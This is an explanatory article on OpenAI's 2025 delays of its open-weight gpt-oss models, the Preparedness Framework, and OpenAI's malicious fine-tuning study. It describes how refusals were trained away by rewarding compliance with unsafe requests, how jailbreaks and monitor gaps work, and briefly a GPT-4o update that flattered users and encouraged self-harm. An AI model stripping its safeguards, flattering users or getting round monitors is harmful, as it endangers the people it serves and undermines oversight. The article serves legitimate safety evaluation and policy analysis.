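# OpenAI's postponements of its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025

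## Open weights and OpenAI's safety thresholds

gpt-oss is a pair of language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published on 5 August 2025. Anyone can download the two models, run them on their own machines and alter them, which OpenAI had not allowed with a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the project on 31 March 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025). The company then postponed the release twice, on 10 June with reference to a research result and on 11 July with reference to safety tests. Two facts lie behind the July explanation. A developer cannot take back a model it has published, and OpenAI had a written policy on models that could help someone do grave harm.

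### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is close to what the developers want. The weights store whatever the model has learned, so anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its models on servers it controls. Users reach these models through a website or an API (an interface for other software), and every request passes through OpenAI's systems. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. This is less than open source in the strict sense, since the developer can keep the training data and much of the code private.

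In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare how OpenAI could respond to problems in two models it released in 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. With gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, OpenAI could stop offering the file but could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded. The model had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written.

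Developers also can't monitor how people use a model on their own hardware. In a comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the company. A user who runs the whole system can also switch off a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

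The remaining safeguard is the caution the developer has trained into the model, which anyone with the weights can try to remove by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does. In the simplest version, someone collects examples of the answers they want and adjusts the weights until the model gives similar answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers use both methods to make a model useful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A hostile user can use them to train the model to stop refusing such requests, for instance by rewarding it each time it complies with one.

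Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at most make the work burdensome. Hosted models can be attacked too. Users trick them into giving forbidden answers with prompts known as "jailbreaks", and some of the research on harmful fine-tuning used the fine-tuning services that companies sell for hosted models. But a company that finds such an attack on its own servers can respond to it.

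### What OpenAI told the US government in 2024

OpenAI had faced the problem of irreversible release before, with GPT-2. It published that model in stages between February and November 2019, starting with a small version, and released the full model after seeing no significant misuse of the earlier versions. In 2020 it released GPT-3 through an API, partly so that it could adjust access if harmful uses appeared.

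OpenAI retold this history in its comment of 27 March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was gathering views for a report to the president on open weights. In the passage most relevant to gpt-oss, OpenAI argued that malicious parties could download a model and modify it to increase its harmful capabilities. It said a rigorous assessment should therefore cover a reasonable range of ways they might do this, including fine-tuning, which testing only the released model would miss.

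OpenAI wanted such assessments only for models that cost on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars to create, because it judged cheaper ones much less likely to pose catastrophic risks. It also conceded that safeguards outside the model would not be effective once the weights were public. If tests one day showed that an open release would pose severe risks, it suggested, the remedy might be to strengthen society's defenses, for example through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

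NTIA received 332 comments. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, published in July 2024, concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks. It also recommended that officials assess marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing technology, including closed models, already allows.

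When Altman announced the open model in March 2025, he wrote on X that OpenAI would put it through the company's usual policy and "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". OpenAI's position on testing has since become common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the analysis of malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of open weights, with the caveat that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

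### The Preparedness Framework in mid-2025

The usual policy was the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards a release needs. The version in force that summer, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April. It deals only with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI follows three fields closely enough to test for them before deployment, and calls them Tracked Categories. In each of them it defines a level called High:

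- **Biological and chemical.** The model gives "novice" actors meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
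- **AI self-improvement.** The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against how the researchers worked in 2024.

High means a significant increase in existing dangers. Critical, the level above it, covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a novel pathogen in the most dangerous class.

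The biology wording leaves much to judgement. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT, so a model could reach High even if it gave novices nothing they couldn't already get from another 2025 model. A separate clause on marginal risk covers competing models. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it has rigorously confirmed this, says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

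The procedure begins with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. If a model is High in biology or cybersecurity, the SAG also judges whether the safeguards against misuse sufficiently reduce the risk, because OpenAI has committed not to deploy the model unless they do. The SAG then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and may act without consulting them, though a committee of the board can review its decisions and the board can reverse them. The SAG's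 findings on gpt-oss are therefore an internal assessment.

Two provisions bear directly on open weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a change that calls for a new assessment. Testers should also approximate what a real adversary could get out of the model, which means fine-tuning it if its weights are public. OpenAI regards any single round of such testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge later.

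The conditions that follow a High finding are harder to meet for an open model. OpenAI lists three kinds of argument it could use to show that malicious users will not cause severe harm: that they cannot get the capability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two. The first depends largely on refusals, which fine-tuning can remove, although OpenAI also names the filtering of dangerous knowledge from the training data. The policy therefore seems to imply that a High finding for gpt-oss in biology or cybersecurity would have come close to barring its open release, unless OpenAI invoked the clause on marginal risk.

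### ChatGPT agent, a High model behind a service

On 17 July 2025, six days after postponing the open model for the second time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks for the user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, which Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted was a first for OpenAI. One decision may have influenced the other, but the closeness of the dates does not establish that.

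OpenAI made the designation as a precaution. It wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small gains could push a model past the threshold without any single gain looking decisive. The outside experts it consulted thought the model would substantially help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still lack practical skills. They also thought some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

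OpenAI could still release the product because it had built several layers of safeguards around the model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second, reasoning model then checks whether an answer is safe to show. Both run on all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI also has human reviewers who can ban accounts, a team that patches newly found jailbreaks, and a programme that gives vetted researchers a less restricted version.

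On a set of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model's own training produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, so only the outer layers could block an unsafe answer in roughly one case in eight. Those layers had gaps too, as the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous items in a deliberately hard test set. But OpenAI expected that anyone trying to build a weapon would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months, which gives reviewers many chances to notice, whereas no one monitors the questions of a person running downloaded weights.

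According to its documentation for the hosted GPT-5 system, OpenAI later treated the system's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, in the same way. Other companies made similar decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

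### The models OpenAI published

The open models released on 5 August were smaller and handled only text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger and 20.9 billion for the smaller. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long intermediate text before they answer, and can search the web and run code if the user supplies the tools. Their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification.

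The gpt-oss models need little hardware for their size. OpenAI stored most of the weights at low numerical precision, so the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one runs on systems with 16. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, a cost that people who download it do not pay.

On standard tests of the time, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted reasoning models. The figures are OpenAI's own.

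| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science (% correct) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 81.4 |
| MMLU, college-level exams (% correct) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 93.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools (% correct) | 19.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming, with tools (Elo rating) | 2622 | 2516 | 2719 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions, no browsing (% correct) | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |

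The last row shows the clearest weakness. The open models know fewer facts than o4-mini, which OpenAI put down to their size.

OpenAI built some precautions into the weights by filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data and training the models to refuse dangerous requests. It acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away or optimise the models directly for harm, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. As published, gpt-oss-120b stayed below the indicative thresholds for High in all three categories. By the standard OpenAI had set out for the NTIA, testing the unmodified model was not enough, so the company also trained copies of it for harm. The SAG judged that these were also below High.

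## The two postponements and the reasons given

On 31 March 2025, the day it announced the open model, OpenAI said it would study harmful fine-tuning. Altman wrote on X that the company would release a "powerful new open-weight language model with reasoning in the coming months", but he set no date. OpenAI planned to speak with developers about how to make the model useful, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. Altman promised Preparedness tests before release, plus "extra work".

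Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI gave more detail the same day, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025). He wrote that the company "will not release models we believe pose catastrophic risks". It was focusing on malicious fine-tuning, which he called adversarial fine-tuning, and other risks specific to open models. OpenAI staff and outside experts would test the model before its public release.

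Heidecke's promise covers only models that OpenAI believes are catastrophically dangerous, and he did not say what evidence would lead the company to believe that. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework, so the rules that applied to gpt-oss in the summer were not the ones in force when he and Altman wrote. Both made clear, however, that OpenAI would test the model before publishing its weights.

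### June: a research result

Altman announced the first postponement on 10 June, writing that OpenAI would "take a little more time" with the model and that people should expect it "later this summer but not june". He explained that the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", which he thought would be "very very worth the wait" but needed a bit longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that the company had planned to release the model before the end of June.

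Altman did not mention safety in this post or say what the researchers had done. They could have made the model more capable, found a cheaper way to run it or done something else. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) and a headline in The Decoder both interpreted a single sentence of the post. The Tom's Guide article speculated that OpenAI had found something to add that would strengthen the model against competitors such as the AI lab Mistral, which had just released its first reasoning models. The Decoder's headline called the result "progress".

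A month later, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) pointed out that Altman had never explained the "amazing" result, and warned readers not to get too excited about marketing language on X. OpenAI does not appear to have identified the result since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it went into gpt-oss, or whether it would have delayed the model for as long as it did.

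### July: safety tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) began as a 10 July report citing the technology site The Verge, which expected OpenAI to publish the model the following week. The Verge expected the model to have abilities similar to those of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and to be available through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Hugging Face and other platforms.

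On Friday 11 July Altman confirmed that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the next week, but said it was delaying the launch because "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He said he was not yet sure how long this would take. He trusted people to build great things with the model, he wrote, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He added that "this is new for us and we want to get it right", apologised for the bad news and said that OpenAI was working "super hard".

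Phillips dates the announcement to Saturday in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, a report for the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, because it was already 12 July in some time zones.

Aidan Clark, whom The Decoder describes as OpenAI's head of research, also posted that day. He called the model "phenomenal" but said that the bar for an open release was high and that OpenAI wanted to be proud of the model "along every axis". He ended by saying that "this one can't be deprecated". Deprecating a model means retiring it from service, as OpenAI regularly does with older models it hosts.

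Phillips wrote that the July announcement echoed the one in June. Both delayed the model, but OpenAI gave different reasons. The June postponement moved the launch from no later than the end of June to the week of 14 July. The July postponement moved it about three more weeks, to 5 August, and OpenAI attributed only this second delay to safety tests. If the July plan had held, OpenAI would have published the weights in the same week as it launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology.

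### What irreversibility explains

Altman argued for waiting because nobody can recall published weights. A company that hosts its model can do some testing after launch, because it can withdraw the model if a test reveals a danger. If a test reveals a danger in an open model after release, the company can warn people but cannot withdraw the model, so it has to run any test whose result might stop the release beforehand.

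The same reasoning bears on how long a developer should wait. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that further testing would reveal a danger serious enough to stop the release, *H* is the expected harm from publishing the model despite that danger, and *C* is the loss from delayed benefits and ground lost to competitors. For a hosted model, *H* includes only the harm that people do before the company notices and intervenes. For an open model, it includes whatever harm anyone does with the weights from then on, so even a small *p* can justify a delay of a few weeks. *H* should count only marginal risk, leaving out harm that people could do equally well with other open models. Altman did not set out his reasoning in this form, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely he thought it was that the tests would find something.

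Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which also makes testing harder. Testers have to estimate what people will later get the model to do, using training methods and tools that may not exist yet.

OpenAI could have reduced the problem by publishing gpt-oss-20b first and the larger model later, as it had released GPT-2 in stages. It published both on the same day and has not said publicly whether it considered a staged release. Altman's remark that this was "new for us" is only partly true, because OpenAI had published the weights of a language model before. However, it had not done so since adopting the Preparedness Framework, or with a model this capable.

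The main weakness of irreversibility as an explanation is the timing. Published weights can't be recalled, but that was as true on 31 March as on 11 July, and OpenAI had made the same point to the US government in 2024. Irreversibility explains why OpenAI would want to finish its tests before publishing, but not why it still had tests to run a few days before a planned launch, more than three months after promising them.

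Several things could account for that. The work announced in March may have overrun. An early result may have worried someone, or the Safety Advisory Group may have asked for deeper testing, as the Framework allows. OpenAI may also have needed a pause for some other reason and used it to run more tests. Altman's wording fits all of these. "Additional" implies that OpenAI had already run some safety tests, but he did not say how the model had done in them.

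Clark's argument is broader than Altman's, since "along every axis" could include quality as well as safety. OpenAI can't retire an open model, so one with a technical fault would stay in circulation under its name long after it had published a better one, which gives the company reason to delay for any serious defect. Clark did not say that the model had a technical defect, but his post is more consistent with that possibility than Altman's is.

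### What the posts left out

Altman did not name the high-risk areas. He probably meant the Framework's three Tracked Categories, but he did not use that term, and "high-risk" has many meanings in discussions of AI. Others made their own assumptions about what he meant. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry on the delay, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), has an AI-generated summary that the OECD does not present as its official view. The summary attributes to Altman "concerns about potential misuse", though his post did not mention misuse. The database's notes on individual press articles also list disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons among the possible harms.

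He also did not say which tests OpenAI would run. A safety test can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, or how much it can help an attacker once someone has fine-tuned away the refusals. OpenAI could improve a poor refusal rate with further training, perhaps within days. But if the model had a dangerous ability that survived this training, the company would have to remove the underlying knowledge, release a weaker model or not release the model at all.

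Most importantly, Altman did not say what result would allow the release to go ahead. The Framework suggests that it would be a finding by the Safety Advisory Group that the model was below High, but OpenAI could also have invoked the Framework's clause on marginal risk. Because he did not state a condition in advance, outsiders could not check later whether the model had met it, or whether any result would have stopped the release. His refusal to give a new date does suggest that the outcome was open, but he might have done the same for any problem whose size OpenAI did not yet know.

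OpenAI filled some of these gaps in August. In his launch statement, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Altman said that OpenAI had worked hard on the most serious safety issues, "especially around biosecurity". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* described "an additional layer of evaluation", in which the company tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b under its Preparedness Framework. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, by the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, examined biology and cybersecurity and reported that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". This is the closest OpenAI has come to stating the condition for release. It explains why the company eventually published the weights, but does not establish that these were the tests Altman was waiting for on 11 July.

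### Rival explanations

Other explanations appeared within hours. The most popular concerned Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 11 July, the day of Altman's post. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the user martinald (2025) started a discussion titled *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*. About two hours later, another user, adidoit, wrote that they were "not sure if it's coincidental" that OpenAI had postponed its model just after such a strong release. Adidoit argued that OpenAI knew it had to raise the bar and could not publish a "middle-of-the-pack" model.

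The only evidence that Kimi K2's release caused the postponement is the coincidence of dates. Gizmodo (2025) reported the speculation and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Unless OpenAI knew about the release in advance, it would have had to assess Kimi K2 and change its own plans within a day. The two models also suited different users. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K2 would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes. OpenAI might still have worried about headlines comparing the two, but outsiders could not judge how its model would fare. The Verge had reported that the model roughly matched o3-mini, while a headline on the Chinese-language site Anue, listed in the OECD database, compared it to GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

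Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, suggested a wider version of the theory on 30 July. He wondered whether "part of the reason for the delay" was that OpenAI wanted its model to be "notably better" than the Chinese models of that month. Willison (2025) listed them with their dates and sizes:

| Release date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion |
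| 21 July | Qwen3-235B (Instruct) | Alibaba | 235 billion |
| 22 July | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Alibaba | 480 billion |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | Alibaba | 235 billion |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5 Air | Z.ai | 355 billion and 106 billion |
| 29–31 July | Three Qwen3 models | Alibaba | 30 billion each |

Kimi K2 was the only one of these models that had been released when Altman postponed the launch, so the others cannot have prompted his decision, though they could have lengthened the delay. Willison offered the idea as a guess and cited no source inside OpenAI. When the gpt-oss models came out, he added only that they were "very impressive".

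The launch gives mixed evidence for this theory. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI declined to publish benchmarks against Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which had recently beaten American rivals on important reasoning tests. The company said in its press briefing that it would leave others to test the models and "make up their own minds". If OpenAI had spent the three weeks trying to overtake the Chinese developers and succeeded, it would have had good reason to publish the comparison. Perhaps it tried and failed, or perhaps that was never its goal. Altman nevertheless called gpt-oss "the best and most usable open model in the world". OpenAI did compare gpt-oss with other open models in one respect, the dangerous abilities of the versions that Wallace and colleagues had altered.

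Competition could also have pushed OpenAI to release the model sooner. Gizmodo thought the delay risked leaving the company further behind Meta, whose Llama models were popular with developers and which was hiring away OpenAI's researchers. BGR wrote that OpenAI could not go without an open model while its rivals had them. If they were right, OpenAI's willingness to postpone anyway suggests it had a serious reason, whether that was safety or a fault in the model. The arrival of Kimi K2 would also have weakened the safety argument for waiting, because releasing an open model adds less risk when a stronger one is already available.

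Yuchen Jin, a commentator on AI, gave a different account in a post on X dated 13 July, dismissing the Kimi theory as "fun". He wrote that, from what he had heard, OpenAI's model was much smaller than Kimi K2 and "super powerful", but that the company had "realized a big issue just before release" for a "frankly absurd" reason he could not share. Jin named no source, and nobody has publicly confirmed his claim. He was right about the size, since gpt-oss-120b has about a ninth as many parameters as Kimi K2, but that does not show he was right about the issue.

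Even if true, Jin's claim would not necessarily contradict Altman's. A problem found just before launch could have been a safety problem, which would explain the timing better than Altman did. It could equally have been a technical fault. Gizmodo raised the possibility that OpenAI would have to retrain the model, which might have pushed the launch towards the autumn. OpenAI released it 25 days after the postponement. That short interval does not rule out retraining, because training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would take about nine days on 10,000 processors. But OpenAI would also have had to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests, so a limited correction seems more plausible than full retraining.

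Some readers rejected the safety explanation. In the Hacker News discussion, a user called ryao asked whether the talk of "safety tests" was "a marketing scheme", arguing that nobody would die because a language model gave an answer its makers disliked. This overlooks the practical help with weapons or cyberattacks that the Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. A better reason for suspicion is that Altman's statement was too vague to check. But missing a launch he had confirmed himself was a poor way to advertise the model.

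### The search for a later account

Internal OpenAI documents became public in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Openness was one of the issues at the trial in Oakland, California. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, in his closing argument, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of enriching themselves while failing to open-source the technology or put safety first. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had publicly amended its certificate to remove the open-source mission. The jury sided with OpenAI. The dispute was about the company's founding purpose and what it owed to Musk, and the coverage has no bearing on why the 2025 model came out late.

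Willison (2026) reprinted an email from the case, dated 1 October 2022, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3 and small enough to run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it "before Stability [AI] or someone else does". He thought this would help discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money.

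Altman's 2022 email makes a competitive motive for gpt-oss more plausible, because he already saw open models as a way to hold back rivals. But he wrote it almost three years before the postponements, and his plan then depended on publishing before anyone else, which was a reason to hurry. By July 2025 others had already published open models, and the email doesn't show whether Altman would then have preferred to publish quickly or wait for a stronger model.

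For the June delay, there is only Altman's sentence about an unexpected result. For the July delay, there are posts by Altman and Clark, and OpenAI's August statements about the tests it ran before publishing the model. Press coverage of the trial and published interviews with OpenAI staff do not seem to contain a fuller account of either postponement, although the court record is large and may contain one.

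## How OpenAI simulated a hostile user

Developers of open models have usually estimated the danger of a release by sending the model harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the worst-case tests on gpt-oss, cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They accept that refusal rates are useful but see a key flaw in them. The rates describe only the released version, not how capable the model will be once someone has trained the refusals away.

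OpenAI has a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on them because it refused to answer, but a fine-tuned copy scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

Wallace and colleagues therefore trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They wanted to know whether gpt-oss was more capable than models already in use, and how easily someone could increase its capabilities once the weights were public. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership, not the researchers, were responsible for deciding whether the release was acceptable.

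OpenAI had run similar tests before. In 2024, it advised the NTIA that testers should try fine-tuning, and said it already tested some modified models, as it had in a study of whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats. It had also tried MFT on the hosted model o4-mini. OpenAI shared those preliminary results and an early draft of the paper with METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities in AI models, when it asked METR to review the method (METR, 2025).

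### The assumed attacker

The results depend on OpenAI's assumptions about who would do the fine-tuning. Its attacker is technically skilled, understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialised data on the dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues suggest a computing budget of seven figures in US dollars. They assume the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do substantial further training on a finished one.

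The simulated attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. At an illustrative price of two dollars an hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost 4.2 million dollars. One million dollars would buy about a quarter of that run, and five million would more than cover it. The richest version of this attacker could therefore afford the computing needed to train a comparable model, but would also need the data, the know-how and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

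Wallace and colleagues do not report what their fine-tuning cost, and OpenAI's model card lists cost estimates as future work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the hypothetical attacker's budget the simulation used.

OpenAI simulated a skilled attacker even though its High threshold in biology concerns help given to novices, because a skilled group could alter the model and pass it on to people with much less training. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which they see as helping them estimate the upper bound of what a novice could gain. In cybersecurity, they worry most about skilled attackers, because they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations.

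Some people who could make the model more dangerous fall outside these assumptions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether gpt-oss would pose risks in that case. Governments and large technology companies presumably fall outside the assumptions too, but they could train a comparable model themselves, so gpt-oss adds little to what they can already do.

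The start-up is harder to dismiss because it might have no bad intentions, and a hostile user who downloaded its model would benefit from work they could never have paid for. Wallace and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem, noting that fine-tuning for harmless purposes, such as general science or security skills, can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. But they only simulated training on the scale their hypothetical attacker could manage.

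### Removing the refusals

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, in which Wallace and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting helpful-only model refused close to 0% of these requests and kept its general ability on tests such as the science benchmark GPQA.

Wallace and colleagues found that the training did not force an attacker to choose between a cooperative model and a capable one. If it had made the model noticeably worse, refusals would have offered some protection even after publication. OpenAI had already used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent. Refusals could therefore contribute very little to the case for publishing gpt-oss. OpenAI had to argue either that a fully cooperative version was too weak to enable severe harm, or that it added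 little to what other models already allowed.

Wallace and colleagues also used the helpful-only model as a control, testing it alongside the copies they trained further in biology and cybersecurity. If a specialised copy did much better than the released model but no better than the helpful-only one, the gain came from compliance rather than the extra training.

### The biology run

For biology, Wallace and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser. gpt-oss had already learned to browse during its original training, but OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves results on tests of biological risk. The researchers therefore trained the model further to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results.

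OpenAI drew the practice material from public sets of biology and chemistry questions and from its own collections, including one made with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with expertise in dangerous biological agents. It also reused the browsing tasks it had used to train Deep Research, its tool for long web investigations, and mixed in the anti-refusal data.

The researchers also generated some training data themselves. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers had o3, a stronger hosted OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to identify them. METR had recommended training data closer to OpenAI's test of this skill.

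Honest laboratory scientists also need to find such mistakes. Most of OpenAI's biology tests are harmless, and the released model refused to a substantial degree on only one of the four main ones. Wallace and colleagues call them benign proxies because they measure steps likely to hold an attacker back without asking for anything plainly malicious. The proxies make testing safer, but a good score shows only that the model could help with those steps, not that someone could complete a weapon with its help.

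Chemistry received much less attention than biology, although the Preparedness Framework puts them in the same category. The training data included some chemistry questions, but all the tests Wallace and colleagues describe in this category concern biology. Their tests therefore provide little direct evidence about gpt-oss and chemical weapons.

They also tried to improve the answers without more training. They had several copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question independently and took the most common answer. This can help when a model is often right but inconsistent. They report results for one biology test, where using more copies did not help.

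### The cybersecurity run

The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions in which the player must find and exploit a weakness in a program, website or encrypted file to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. They suit reinforcement learning because a computer can immediately check whether the flag is correct.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 of these challenges from high-school and university competitions and from a set without a difficulty rating. The challenges covered areas such as cryptography, digital forensics, attacks on web applications and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The model could browse the web and run commands in a terminal on an isolated computer with common security-testing software.

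With so few puzzles, a model can start to memorise solutions instead of learning skills that carry over to new puzzles. The researchers therefore used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, after removing the few challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five emulated computer networks, where it had to carry out longer operations with several linked steps.

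Anti-refusal training made no difference in cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss never refused any of the test tasks. Any improvement had to come from better skills or better use of tools. The researchers tried having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. They also measured how much repeated attempts raised the share of challenges solved, since a real attacker can try again after failing. They argue that repeated attempts are practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses on their own machines, but that needing them would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

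### Why reinforcement learning

OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning rather than supervised training on example answers, which earlier researchers had used to remove safeguards. In the model card, OpenAI calls reinforcement learning "the most apt technical approach" and says that its own system adds abilities while preserving the way the model reasons. MFT extended the kind of training that had taught gpt-oss to reason, so Wallace and colleagues expected improvements only in the areas they targeted, with no dramatic change in the model's general abilities.

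OpenAI briefly tested supervised training, but only for cybersecurity. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to practice challenges, collected from an internal precursor of o3. Because another model's text may not suit the way gpt-oss works through a problem, OpenAI also tried having gpt-oss rewrite the solutions in its own words first. Neither version helped. None of the additional methods OpenAI tried in cybersecurity, including repeatedly sampling next steps, added more than four percentage points.

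That is reasonable evidence against supervised training on capture-the-flag challenges, but it does not show whether supervised training would work for biology. Much of the difficulty in biology is knowing obscure facts, and a model might learn facts from examples more easily than it learns the habits needed for a long technical task. Wallace and colleagues do not report trying supervised training on biology.

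OpenAI describes the training system it used as "field-leading", and few people outside the largest AI companies would have had anything as good in August 2025. The simulation may therefore have exceeded what most hostile users could do at the time. Because the weights remain available, this advantage shrinks as training tools improve.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

A model that can browse the web during a test may find the answers online and get credit for a skill it does not have. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by rewarding the model for searching for them.

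For the cybersecurity challenges, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to list websites that contained the challenges' solutions or source code. They repeated the search a few times to make the list thorough, then blocked every site on it. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They did not observe the model cheating with its browser.

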